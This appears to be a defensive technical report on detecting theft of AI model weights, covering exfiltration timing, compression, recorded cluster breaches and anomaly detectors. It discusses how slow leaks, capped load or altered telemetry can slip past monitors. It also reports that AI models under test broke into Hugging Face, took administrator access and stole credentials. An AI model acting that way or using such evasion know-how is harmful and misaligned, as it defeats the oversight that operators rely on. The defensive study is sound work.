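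The equations also assume that detection ends the theft at once. If the response takes *d* days, the defender must detect the theft at least *d* days before it finishes, so the exponent becomes T − *d*. A two-day response hardly matters in a theft lasting 188 days, but it takes more than half the available time in one lasting 3.7 days.

The calculation also favours the defender by assuming that a thief caught before the last piece leaves gets nothing of value. RAND warns that a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous, so M could be too high.

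### How far can a thief compress a large model?

The 32-fold figure goes beyond Brown and colleagues' tests of retained ability, which measured the MMLU scores of two small language models at several levels of compression.

| Model | Compression | Score after compression | Original score | Share of score retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 | 98% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 | 97% |
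| 1.5 billion parameters | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 | 86% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 | 93% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 | 87% |
| 7 billion parameters | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 | 69% |

The last column makes the compressed models look better than they are, because guessing alone earns about 25 points. The paper describes the 14-fold result as 16-fold, which slightly changes the transfer time.

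The larger model did worse even with milder compression, but it also had only a twentieth as much retraining, so this comparison doesn't show whether size helps or hurts. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could shrink 160-fold, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

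So the evidence for large commercial models is indirect. M also assumes 2 bytes per weight. A company that serves its model at half a byte per weight has already compressed it 4-fold, so compressing the original 32-fold would shrink the served version only another 8-fold. For planning a defence, 16-fold compression seems a reasonable assumption. In the text-only case, the theft would then take 375 days and have a 69% chance of success.

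Making the weights harder to compress has helped little so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression and found an improvement of only 3–10%. If a 10% improvement meant a 10% larger file, the 188 days would become 206.

### If faster theft is easier to detect

The model's most serious problem is that *p* stays the same however fast the thief works. Using ten times as many accounts cuts the time to a tenth without raising the daily risk, so the fastest theft always looks safest. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly allow for it by capping the thief at 0.2% of users, on the grounds that a larger share would be easy to detect. Below that cap, the daily risk still doesn't change with the number of accounts.

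A more realistic model would let the daily risk grow with the number of bits stolen per day. The table varies only the number of accounts, using the text-only case with 32-fold compression. All three versions use Brown and colleagues' daily risk of 0.001 at 200,000 accounts. The last row exceeds their cap to show the effect of faster theft.

| Accounts | Time needed | Success if risk is fixed | Success if risk grows in proportion to the rate | Success if risk grows with the square of the rate |
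|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,875 days | 15% | 83% | 98% |
| 200,000 | 188 days | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2,000,000 | 19 days | 98% | 83% | 14% |

If the daily risk of detection is proportional to the rate of theft, the total risk depends only on the number of bits stolen. A theft that is ten times faster carries ten times the risk each day but takes a tenth as many days. Compression still helps the thief as much as before, but adding accounts no longer helps.

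If the risk of detection grows faster than the rate of theft, the original model's advice reverses and slow theft becomes safer for the thief. There is a statistical reason to expect something like this. When a leak is much smaller than the normal variation in traffic, the evidence in each day's readings grows roughly with the square of the leak's size. A leak at a tenth of the speed then gives about a hundredth of the evidence per day, and since it lasts ten times as long, about a tenth of the evidence in total.

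Nobody has measured which curve a real detector follows. A simple volume alarm would produce a step, with almost no chance of detection below its threshold and a high chance above it. The threshold would then be the real egress limit, because a thief could take data at just under that rate indefinitely. A theft of 600 MB a day, hidden in answers that the service sends anyway, might never reach the threshold. One way to deal with that is to lower *s*, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes to do by checking the answers. Cutting *s* from 0.1 to 0.01 would lengthen the theft from 188 days to 1,875.

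A slow theft is also worth less to the thief, because new models make old weights less valuable. After two years, to use Rinberg's example, a theft would no longer matter much. The 20,000-account theft in the table would take more than five years, so by that standard it would fail even with a 98% chance of going undetected.

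## Which attacks on AI clusters have been recorded, and can they stand in for theft?

Intruders in AI clusters have mostly wanted computing power and credentials. Some ran cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. Others collected passwords and access keys. In October 2026, an intruder also reached unfinished models. Because there are very few examples of weight theft to train a detector on, researchers and operators use other attacks as stand-ins. Of these, mining has the most real cases.

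### Miners in Kubeflow and Ray

Kubeflow is a popular set of tools for machine learning on Kubernetes. In late May 2021, Microsoft's security researchers noticed a burst of new pods on many clusters at the same time. Weizman (2021) reports in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* that the attackers used Kubeflow dashboards that operators had left open to the internet. They deployed at least two cryptocurrency mining pods on each cluster, one for CPUs and one for GPUs.

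The pods ran official copies of TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, so a check for unfamiliar software would have missed them. Microsoft noticed them because they started simultaneously across many clusters, and it confirmed the mining from the command each container ran at startup. It published its warning on 8 June, probably within two weeks of the first pods appearing. The operator of a single cluster, unable to compare it with others, would have seen only a few new pods with ordinary names.

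Attackers mining cryptocurrency on Ray servers went unnoticed for longer. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, and its makers intend it for closed networks. In March 2024, the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers used exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign by a different group. Oligo identified it in early November 2025, when it looked into Ray again after noticing that some of its customers used the program. The attackers may have been active since September 2024, about 14 months earlier.

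The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and stole the password to a company's production database. Their scripts also shut down miners that other criminals were running on the same machines. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft report published in August, describes a similar mix of aims in attacks on AI gateways, which pass an organisation's requests on to several AI models and often store the access keys for them. Intruders exploited a gateway called LiteLLM, stole credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency.

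### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with some safeguards turned off, and the models were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attackers compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They went from running code in one pod to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

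Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the alarm came from a system that collects security telemetry and uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. A combination of signals revealed the attack about two days after the production systems were first compromised. The IT company noze summarizes a later, longer account in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to that summary, several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack that could have revealed it sooner, but nobody connected them in time. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

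OpenAI took longer to notice its side of the incident. The events that led to the breach began on 8 July, and OpenAI started investigating after an alert on 19 July about unusual calls to identity services. A monitoring tool had already flagged a scan of the internal network on 27 June. Responders traced the scan to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The tool had worked but people misjudged what the June alert meant, so a better detector would not have fixed that problem.

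Neither company says GPU readings triggered its alarm, and they would probably have been little use here. The models targeted credentials and files, which they could get without heavy computation on Hugging Face's GPUs. An alarm for large outgoing transfers might also have missed their downloads. One private file they took was 731 MB, about a twentieth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. Network records were more useful afterwards, when Hugging Face used flow logs to rule out bulk extraction.

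### Has anyone stolen weights from a cluster?

A breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, comes closer to weight theft than any of these cases. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody had used its internal credentials without permission. Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. They reached those machines on 24 October and ran an unauthorised workload that exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

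Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the damage to a limited set of accounts included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished model weights. The reports differ on timing, with Claims Journal linking the models to the first breach and 杨 placing the wider loss of customer data in the second. Neither reports the theft of a finished model.

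It is less certain whether the ShadowRay attackers stole models. Some of the compromised machines held companies' own models, and Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo write that the attackers could have stolen them. Wiz, another security company, lists models among the data taken. Oligo's more cautious account is more reliable because Oligo did the original investigation.

Weights have also leaked without a break-in. In early 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a public download link. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. Both copies apparently came from people who had received them legitimately, so monitoring the developer's own cluster would not have detected either leak.

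News reports sometimes use "model theft" to mean distillation, which copies no weights. For example, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude.

| Incident | What the intruders ran or took | What revealed it | Time until discovery |
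|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow, 2021 | CPU and GPU miners | A burst of similar pods on many clusters | Probably under two weeks |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–2025 | Miners; database credentials | Outside researchers studying Ray | Up to 14 months |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Credentials, internal data and code | A combination of security signals | About two days |
| Fireworks AI, second breach, October 2026 | An unauthorised workload; customer data | Not specified in these accounts | Same day, according to 杨 |

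Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. Uber says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and that its alerts never fired (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Someone who used a valid account to copy a checkpoint from storage could escape notice in the same way.

The attackers' motive may help explain why recorded attacks so often involve computing power and credentials. 杨 describes the Fireworks breach as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Some victims have run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. A criminal with a working access key can sell a model's answers without copying the model or finding GPUs to run it. In the cluster, the resold requests look like ordinary serving, so billing and account records are better places to look for them than GPU counters.

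### Why there are so few labelled thefts

To learn from past attacks, a detector needs telemetry from the time of each attack, with the attack periods labeled. Almost no such data is public for weight theft. Victims and investigators instead publish dates, lists of affected data and technical clues. Lumelsky and Elbaz, for example, list dozens of network addresses, file names and file fingerprints from ShadowRay 2.0. These are excellent for signature detection, but nobody can train an anomaly detector for GPU readings on them.

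Hugging Face has something closer to a labelled dataset. Its investigators recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking models. If the company matched the times of those actions to its own telemetry, it could label what happened minute by minute. The labelled data would help recognise stolen credentials and movement between machines. It would contain little about copying hundreds of gigabytes, because the attacking models did not copy that much.

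The record is also biased towards attacks that are easy to find. A miner has to keep running to make money, so the victim has months to notice a high bill or a slow machine. A thief who copies a file can leave the same day. If windows are 30 seconds long, a miner running on one node for 30 days yields 86,400 attack windows, while copying the 3.6 TB example model at 100 Gbit/s takes 288 seconds and yields about ten. Even if thefts were as common as mining, a collection of labelled attack windows would therefore consist almost entirely of mining.

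For the same reason, the small number of known thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a stolen model.

### How to detect a miner

A cryptocurrency miner repeats one small calculation on slightly different inputs until it finds a result that meets a set condition. Most miners join a pool, which shares out the work and the earnings through a central server. Defenders can look for several signs of this activity.

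The first is steady load. A miner doesn't wait for user requests or save checkpoints, so it can run at the same level for days. High utilisation alone is weak evidence of mining, because healthy training runs have it too. But training nodes also exchange data constantly, whereas a miner needs hardly any network traffic. A GPU that is busy for hours with no requests, no training job and almost no traffic is worth investigating.

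Hardware counters built into processors provide more detail, because mining algorithms use a chip in a characteristic way. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining Using HPC* (2020), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues trained a classifier on these counters. They covered all the currencies mined by the ten largest pools, which had 84% of the market in late 2018, and tested the method on two processors. The classifier was nearly perfect with samples as short as five seconds.

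A miner also has to contact its pool to receive work and send results. Blocking known pool addresses catches careless miners. Encryption hides the messages' content, but their sizes and timing still follow a pattern. Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues tested this in *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2021), using traffic from Bitcoin, Monero and Bytecoin software, some of it sent through an encrypted tunnel. Their classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

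These results are strong, but they would look weaker in a large cluster where attacks are rare. If half of the test samples were mining, and precision and recall were both 96%, the false positive rate would be 4%. With the same recall and false positive rate, if only one window in 1,000 contained mining, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Both studies came before today's large language-model clusters, where legitimate programs can keep a GPU fully busy for weeks. An operator would need to repeat the tests on training and serving workloads before relying on either method.

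### What ShadowRay 2.0 means for simple thresholds

The simplest mining alarm fires when utilisation stays above a fixed level, such as 90%. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers limited their use of processors to about 60% to avoid attention, so such an alarm could miss them.

That figure is a share of the cluster. In one large cluster, CPU load was 100% on about 60% of the machines. A threshold on each machine's load would have caught the mining, which the same threshold on the cluster's average would have missed. An attacker could still limit the load on each machine, though.

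Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilisation while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use. Lumelsky and Elbaz take this as a sign of a miner whose work the dashboard failed to register, and they also report significant GPU use on several compromised clusters. The attack therefore kept reported GPU use low, but this doesn't mean that the GPUs were idle. An independent reading from NVML or DCGM might have shown the load if the attackers had not tampered with it.

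Full GPU memory with no activity isn't suspicious in itself, because a model waiting for requests looks the same. Power draw would be a useful second check, since a GPU mining cryptocurrency should draw far more than one waiting for requests.

Lowering the threshold would catch more miners, but it would also flag more ordinary work. The operator can do better by comparing each GPU's readings with the jobs scheduled on it and the requests it received, then flagging any load that these don't account for. By that standard, 30% utilisation on a GPU with no assigned work is more suspicious than 99% during a training run.

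### Can a mining detector catch a theft?

Mining and weight theft often begin in similar ways, with a stolen credential, a new pod or a connection to an unfamiliar address, but they look very different once the intruder is inside. Records of mining attacks are therefore useful for testing whether an operator would notice the first steps of a theft.

| Reading | Mining | Copying weights |
|---|---|---|
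| GPU computation | High or moderate for days or months | Often unchanged |
| GPU power | Raised | Often unchanged |
| Outgoing network traffic | Small, regular messages | The size of the copy |
| Storage | Little activity | A read of the whole checkpoint, if the copy comes from storage |
| Duration | As long as possible | Minutes at full speed, months if the thief leaks slowly |

A detector trained on mining learns to flag unexplained computation. Copying weights straight from storage doesn't change the GPU readings, so the detector flags windows during a theft only as often as it flags harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, it could find 99% of miners but have only about a 10% chance of raising an alarm, by chance, during a theft lasting ten windows.

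Mining also makes a weak detector look good because it lasts so long. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of flagging each attack window, it will almost certainly flag at least one of the 120 windows in an hour of mining, but it will miss a ten-window theft completely about 35% of the time. In practice, neighbouring windows are similar, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next, and both attacks would escape more often than this calculation suggests.

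Mining is a fairer substitute for theft when the thief uses the cluster's GPUs. A thief who compresses the weights before sending them, as Brown and colleagues describe, adds computation that doesn't come from any request or training job. Like mining, the workload at Fireworks was an unauthorised program, but a monitor could have detected it from GPU readings only if it used a GPU. If a detector catches mining well, that is relevant evidence that it could catch thefts like these, but it doesn't show how often thieves would leave such a trace.

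### Other stand-in attacks

Operators can also create their own examples of theft. The methods differ in how closely they resemble real theft and how many labelled windows they produce.

| Stand-in | What it tests | Labelled examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Unexplained computation | Many | Copies no weights |
| Simulated transfer | Traffic from storage, GPUs and nodes | As many as the operator wants | Leaves out the break-in |
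| Internal attack exercise | The whole defence, including people | A few a year | Too few to train a detector |
| Injected fault | Whether monitoring notices a disturbance | Many | No intruder, and no data leaves |

A simulated transfer is the closest match for copying the weights. The operator creates a file of random numbers as large as the model, stores it in the same place as the real weights and sends it to a machine the operator controls outside the cluster. Anyone who intercepts the file gets nothing of value. The operator knows exactly when the transfer started and stopped, and can repeat it at different speeds, on idle and busy nodes, and during a backup.

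These tests need checking too, as the implausible PCIe reading in the L40S simulation showed. Comparing the number of bytes sent with the number received would immediately expose a similar problem. A harder problem is that the operator tests only the routes somebody has thought of. A detector trained on one script may learn features specific to that script, such as its steady speed or pod name, and miss a thief who works differently.

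An internal attack team, or red team, can supply some of that variety. Its members try to reach the dummy file as a real intruder would, choosing their own route. This tests whether the company can detect stolen credentials, odd login times and movement between machines, as well as the final transfer. It also measures how long people take to respond, which mattered at OpenAI, where responders let the test continue after the June alert. But each exercise takes skilled people days or weeks, so a company that runs four a year gets four labelled attacks, which are more useful for testing a detector than for training one.

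Injected faults are easy to produce and repeat, but they are the least like theft, because a fault usually degrades the main job's performance, while a careful copy of the weights may leave it running at full speed. Engineers deliberately overload a processor, slow down a network link or disconnect a GPU, then check whether the monitoring detects the fault. Xu and colleagues tested their system this way. Faults are more useful for testing the monitoring itself. If an operator disconnects a GPU's telemetry on purpose and no alert appears, an intruder who did the same would probably go unnoticed.

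Simulated transfers are therefore the best source of training examples for a detector that relies on GPU and network readings, while occasional red-team exercises are a better test of the whole system. The examples should also include cryptocurrency mining as a case of unexplained computation. Operators should report the detection rate for mining separately, because in a combined figure, thousands of easily detected mining windows could hide a failure to detect copying.

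## How can a detector be trained without examples of theft?

An operator with no recorded thefts can still define harmless activity and treat anything else as suspicious. Administrators can write rules listing what each pod may do, or a program can learn normal pod behavior from telemetry. Rules are the place to start because they work best where the list is short.

### Written rules

By default, a Kubernetes pod can open a connection to any address. Administrators restrict this with a network policy, which lists the connections that a group of pods may make. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* includes a ready-made policy that blocks all outgoing connections from every pod in a namespace (a named division of the cluster), to which administrators then add exceptions. A training pod might need to connect only to the other pods in its job, the storage service and the server that looks up network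 names.

Kernel monitors can enforce finer rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing AI agents on Kubernetes, uses Tetragon to kill any process that tries to open a credential file in a sandbox that should not have one. A similar rule could allow only the model server to open the weight file.

Rules like these work better than learned detectors when legitimate behaviour is narrow. They are effective from the first day, a single violation is enough to act on, and the alert shows which rule was broken. They can also block a connection before any data leaves. If a training pod that should never contact the internet tries to send 50 kB to an unknown address, a statistical detector might score it as barely unusual, but a rule would block it.

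Network policies have several gaps, though:

- They do nothing unless the cluster's networking software supports them.
- Most networking software ignores them for pods that share their node's network address.
- They reliably cover only the three protocols TCP, UDP and SCTP. RDMA traffic may also escape them because it bypasses the kernel, where much of this software does its filtering.
- They cannot log blocked connections, so another tool has to report the attempt.

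A thief can also misuse a permitted route. If a rule lets a pod reach a cloud storage service, the pod may be able to upload weights to an outsider's account on the same service. A limit on the number of bytes sent would help, but the normal number changes with the workload, so learning what is normal becomes useful.

### From telemetry to a score

Most detectors that learn from normal data follow the same steps:

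1. Cut the telemetry into windows. Unveil, the host-based monitor that Chen and colleagues built, takes a reading every tenth of a second and uses 3-second windows that start one second apart.
2. Summarise each window as a list of numbers, called features, such as the average, the variance and the trend of each reading.
3. Fit a model to the features of harmless windows.
4. Score other harmless windows with the model, and set an alarm threshold that few of them exceed.

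A theft detector could reasonably start with the nine NVML counters in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, but it should also measure the bytes leaving each node and each storage service.

Mistakes in the second and fourth steps can be easy to miss. *Prodigy* (Aksar, Sencan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for supercomputers that computes 794 features for each of 156 measurements, then keeps the 2,000 of these roughly 124,000 numbers that best separate healthy runs from faulty ones. Choosing them required a few dozen labelled faults. Features chosen to find overloaded processors might leave out the outgoing bytes that reveal a theft, so an operator could use simulated transfers to choose them instead.

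Prodigy's default threshold is the 99th percentile of its training samples' scores. A model fits the data it trained on better than new data, so more than 1% of new harmless samples may exceed that threshold. Setting aside some harmless windows for the fourth step avoids this problem.

### Distances and clusters

The simplest score for one reading is the number of standard deviations between it and the average. For several readings, the Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how they vary together:

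D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of readings in the new window, μ is the list of each reading's average on harmless data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which ones rise and fall together.

Suppose that GPU power and outgoing traffic on a serving node have a correlation of 0.9. In a busy window, both are two standard deviations above average, and D is 2.1. In another window, traffic is just as high but power is average, and D is 4.6. The second window is more suspicious because traffic has risen without the GPU work that normally goes with it.

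One average is a poor description of a node that sometimes loads a model, sometimes serves it and sometimes waits. A Gaussian mixture model describes normal activity as several clusters:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(x | μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and covariance, and each π is the share of windows in that cluster. A low p(x) means the window is far from every common kind of activity. eACGM, the monitor by Xu and colleagues, fits this kind of model to recent data, such as the past hour's. It flags a sample if the density is too low even in the cluster that fits it best, which is close to measuring the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

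### Isolation forests and autoencoders

An isolation forest does not assume any shape for normal data. It repeatedly picks a random feature and a random value, and splits the windows into those above and below it, until each window is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual windows tend to need fewer splits. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024), a survey, credits the method to Liu and colleagues in 2008. The usual score is:

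score = 2^(−h/c)

In this formula, h is the average number of splits over many random trees, and c is the number expected for a typical window. For trees built from 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that averages 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that averages 12 scores 0.44.

Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding points that lie apart from the rest. A thief who copied the weights slowly enough to keep every reading close to many others would not produce such a point.

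An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a window's features into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild them. After training on harmless windows, it should rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. Prodigy uses a variational autoencoder, a version that adds some randomness to the compressed list, and scores each sample by its average error:

error = (|x₁ − x̂₁| + |x₂ − x̂₂| + … + |x_N − x̂_N|) / N

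Each x is an original feature and each x̂ is its rebuilt version. A large error in one feature can be hard to see in an average over 2,000 features, so a detector for weight theft should also check outgoing traffic separately.

### Learned state machines

The methods above mostly judge each window separately. A state machine also takes account of the order of events. It consists of states joined by transitions, and each transition has a probability learned from normal activity. The probability of a sequence is the product of its transitions. In an example by Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022), in *Learning State Machines to Monitor and Detect Anomalies on a Kubernetes Cluster*, a sequence of four events has a probability of

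0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.096

A sequence with a very low probability raises an alarm.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a small cluster with one coordinating machine and three workers. It ran ordinary web software, including a blog, a guestbook and a remote-login server. Thirty people used these programs for two hours. During the second hour, the researchers launched three attacks: a break-in that started in one pod and gained control of a node, a flood of requests that overloaded the login server, and an intrusion that installed a Bitcoin miner.

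The state machine learned only from the first hour. It turned each network flow record into a symbol based on its protocol, byte count and duration. The researchers compared three ways of grouping the byte counts and durations: by size, by how often each value appeared, and by context, meaning the values just before and after.

| Method | Grouping | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | Context | 98.8–99.2% | 0.97–0.98 |
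| State machine | Size | 88.3–88.8% | 0.70–0.72 |
| State machine | Frequency | 79.6–82.8% | 0.66–0.69 |
| Isolation forest | None | 37% | 0.0006 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that the detector correctly passes. Random guessing scores about 50%, so the isolation forest's 37% suggests that there was a problem with its inputs and that the comparison of methods was not fair.

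A follow-up paper, *ENCODE* (Cao, Blaise and colleagues, 2022), supports that reading. The researchers tested the context grouping with several kinds of model, and the isolation forest improved greatly. On the Kubernetes data, a sequence-predicting neural network had an F1 score of 0.73 with this grouping and 0.33 with grouping by size. However, the researchers derived the groups from the training and test data together, which a live monitor can't do. They also found that rare but harmless connections were scored as anomalous. They recommended showing analysts a graph of scores over time, since a real attack often produced a cluster of peaks.

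These are early results from a cluster that ran no AI models, and none of the attacks copied a large file. The idea still suits weight theft, because a pod loads a model in a fixed order: it starts, reads the checkpoint, fills GPU memory and begins to answer requests. If a pod read the checkpoint but never loaded it into GPU memory, the sequence would be improbable, even if the read itself looked normal.

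### What to compare a workload with

Every learned detector needs a reference for normal activity. It can use the workload's past activity, similar workloads running at the same time, or a baseline run that the operator knows is healthy.

| Reference | Strength | Weakness for detecting theft |
|---|---|---|
| The workload's own past | Needs no preparation | Misses a theft that began before monitoring did |
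| Its peers | Allows for daily cycles and changes that affect everyone | Misses a theft that affects all the peers alike |
| A healthy baseline run | Gives a fixed standard that later activity cannot alter | Needs repeating for new models, software and hardware |

Chen and colleagues designed Unveil to compare a workload with its own past because they consider the other two references, peer machines and healthy runs, unreliable in a commercial cloud. Operators often set up machines in batches, so one mistake can affect every peer from the start. Healthy runs are expensive, and cloud hardware varies too much for one baseline to fit all of it.

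These objections matter less for an AI company's most valuable model, which often runs on many near-identical nodes. Those nodes are a good live reference for one another, provided that the operator compares nodes from different replicas. A thief who copies the weights from GPU memory would disturb all the nodes in one replica in much the same way, so they would still look normal next to each other. A baseline run for each new model version is also practical, since the company already tests each version before release.

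### Predicting a pod's outgoing traffic

A serving pod's outgoing traffic depends mainly on how many tokens it generates, so a detector can predict one from the other and score the difference. Suppose an operator fits a straight line to a week of harmless 30-second windows and gets:

predicted bytes = 1 MB + 200 bytes × tokens

The 1 MB covers health checks and other background messages. A token is a few bytes of text, but this service sends each one in a separate message, and the message overhead brings the total to 200 bytes. The predictions are typically off by 0.5 MB, the standard deviation of the error.

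| Window | Tokens | Predicted | Measured | Excess | Score (excess ÷ 0.5 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy afternoon | 120,000 | 25 MB | 25.4 MB | 0.4 MB | 0.8 |
| Quiet night | 5,000 | 2 MB | 1.8 MB | −0.2 MB | −0.4 |
| Quiet night, copying at 0.5 MB/s | 5,000 | 2 MB | 17 MB | 15 MB | 30 |
| Quiet night, copying at 10 kB/s | 5,000 | 2 MB | 2.3 MB | 0.3 MB | 0.6 |

An alarm on total traffic would have to allow at least 25 MB per window to avoid going off every afternoon, so it would miss both thefts. Comparing traffic with the prediction would reveal the faster theft in its first window. At 0.5 MB/s, copying a 14 GB model would take nearly eight hours, which leaves plenty of time to respond.

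The slower theft doesn't stand out in any one window, but it adds 864 MB over a day. If the prediction errors are independent, they add up to only about 27 MB over the day's 2,880 windows, so the daily total should reveal the theft easily.

But a small bias in the prediction also adds up. If the pod averages 60,000 tokens per window, a software update that adds 5 bytes of packaging to each token creates the same daily excess of 864 MB. The operator needs to refit the line after updates. The token count also has to come from a system that an intruder on the pod can't alter.

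### Turning a score into a p-value

A score of 30 looks alarming if errors follow a bell curve, but network traffic often has rare, extreme bursts. A conformal p-value avoids assuming any particular curve by ranking the new score among the scores of harmless windows. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the formula:

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

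Here n is the number of harmless windows in the reference set, which must be separate from the windows used to fit the model. If the new window is also harmless and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 windows. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore flags at most 1% of harmless windows on average, whichever model produced the scores.

With 999 harmless windows, a score higher than all of them gives

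p = (1 + 0) / (999 + 1) = 0.001

The numerator of the fraction is at least 1, so n harmless windows can't give a value below 1/(n + 1). In this example, scores of 30 and 3,000 would both get 0.001. An operator who wants about one false alarm a day in a 1,000-node cluster with 2.88 million windows a day needs a threshold of roughly one in 2.88 million, and so needs about that many harmless windows. The cluster produces them in a day, but one node would take 1,000 days. Pooling windows across nodes is reasonable only if the nodes do the same work.

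The guarantee is also only an average over possible reference sets, so an operator who happens to record an unusually quiet week could get a higher false positive rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound on the false positive rate at every threshold, which holds for any detector with a chosen level of confidence. Both methods assume that harmless windows are independent of each other, but neighbouring windows from one pod are not, so a day of telemetry contains less information than the same number of independent windows would.

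### Evidence from performance monitoring

The most detailed tests of these methods on computing clusters come from performance monitoring. Those tests looked for faults that slow down legitimate work, not for theft.

Aksar and colleagues report that Prodigy reached an F1 of 0.95 on Eclipse, a 1,488-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. The faults it had to detect were programs that competed for processors, cache or memory, or gradually used up memory. They left out network faults because the one they tried disturbed only jobs on two nodes. They also chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data. An operator with no labelled attacks couldn't do that, so 0.95 is optimistic.

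Chen and colleagues tested Prodigy and eACGM while fine-tuning a small language model on two GPUs. They deliberately ran a communication process on a processor far from the network card, which made the job take 10.5% longer. Prodigy was trained on one healthy run, and more than half of its error values for later healthy runs exceeded its alarm threshold. eACGM's scores did not distinguish healthy runs from degraded ones.

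The test put both tools at a disadvantage. Prodigy had only one run of training data, and eACGM had to work from outside the virtual machine, as a cloud operator would, without most of its software measurements.

eACGM's own results are modest even with full access. On hardware contention, it found about 60% of the faults, with an accuracy of 65%. Methods trained on labelled faults did no better: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, also reached only 64%. The GPU readings themselves may therefore have contained too little information, in which case labelled thefts would not rescue a detector that relied on similar readings.

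### How Unveil works

Unveil collects about 400 measurements from each host, after its designers removed about 300 that mostly duplicated others. It summarises the measurements in each 3-second window and passes the results to three models: a score based on standard deviations, a Mahalanobis distance and an isolation forest. The first five windows, which cover seven seconds, form the initial reference. After that, Unveil compares each window with all the earlier ones and flags it if at least two models classify it as anomalous.

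It then tries to identify the cause. It lists the three kinds of measurement that changed most and looks for a similar pattern, or fingerprint, in a library of known faults. Chen and colleagues tested different ways of combining the models:

| Models that must agree | Share of flagged windows with the right fingerprint | Share of windows with that fingerprint that the models flagged | Share of flags in healthy runs that matched a known fault |
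|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 6.1% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| At least two | 40.0% | 51.2% | 0% |
| All three | 21.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

Requiring two models to agree was the best compromise, but these figures are not detection and false positive rates, because the researchers had no independent record of which windows each fault affected. The zeros in the last column mean that no flags in healthy runs matched a known fault, not that Unveil raised no flags. An operator looking for weight theft has no library of real theft fingerprints, so the unmatched flags would matter most. Simulated transfers could supply the first fingerprints for such a library.

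Unveil took an average of 35 to 164 seconds to detect three of the faults. In two tests with large language models serving requests, it took 31 and 34 seconds. At 100 Gbit/s, these times would be short enough to detect a 3.6 TB copy before it finished, which takes 288 seconds, but not a compressed 225 GB copy, which takes 18 seconds.

Unveil did not identify two other faults, neither of which measurably slowed the language models. Chen and colleagues consider this desirable because operators don't want alerts about harmless problems. But a thief who copies weights carefully may not slow the model either, so Unveil might miss the theft. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that Unveil can miss a problem that was present from the start and stayed stable.

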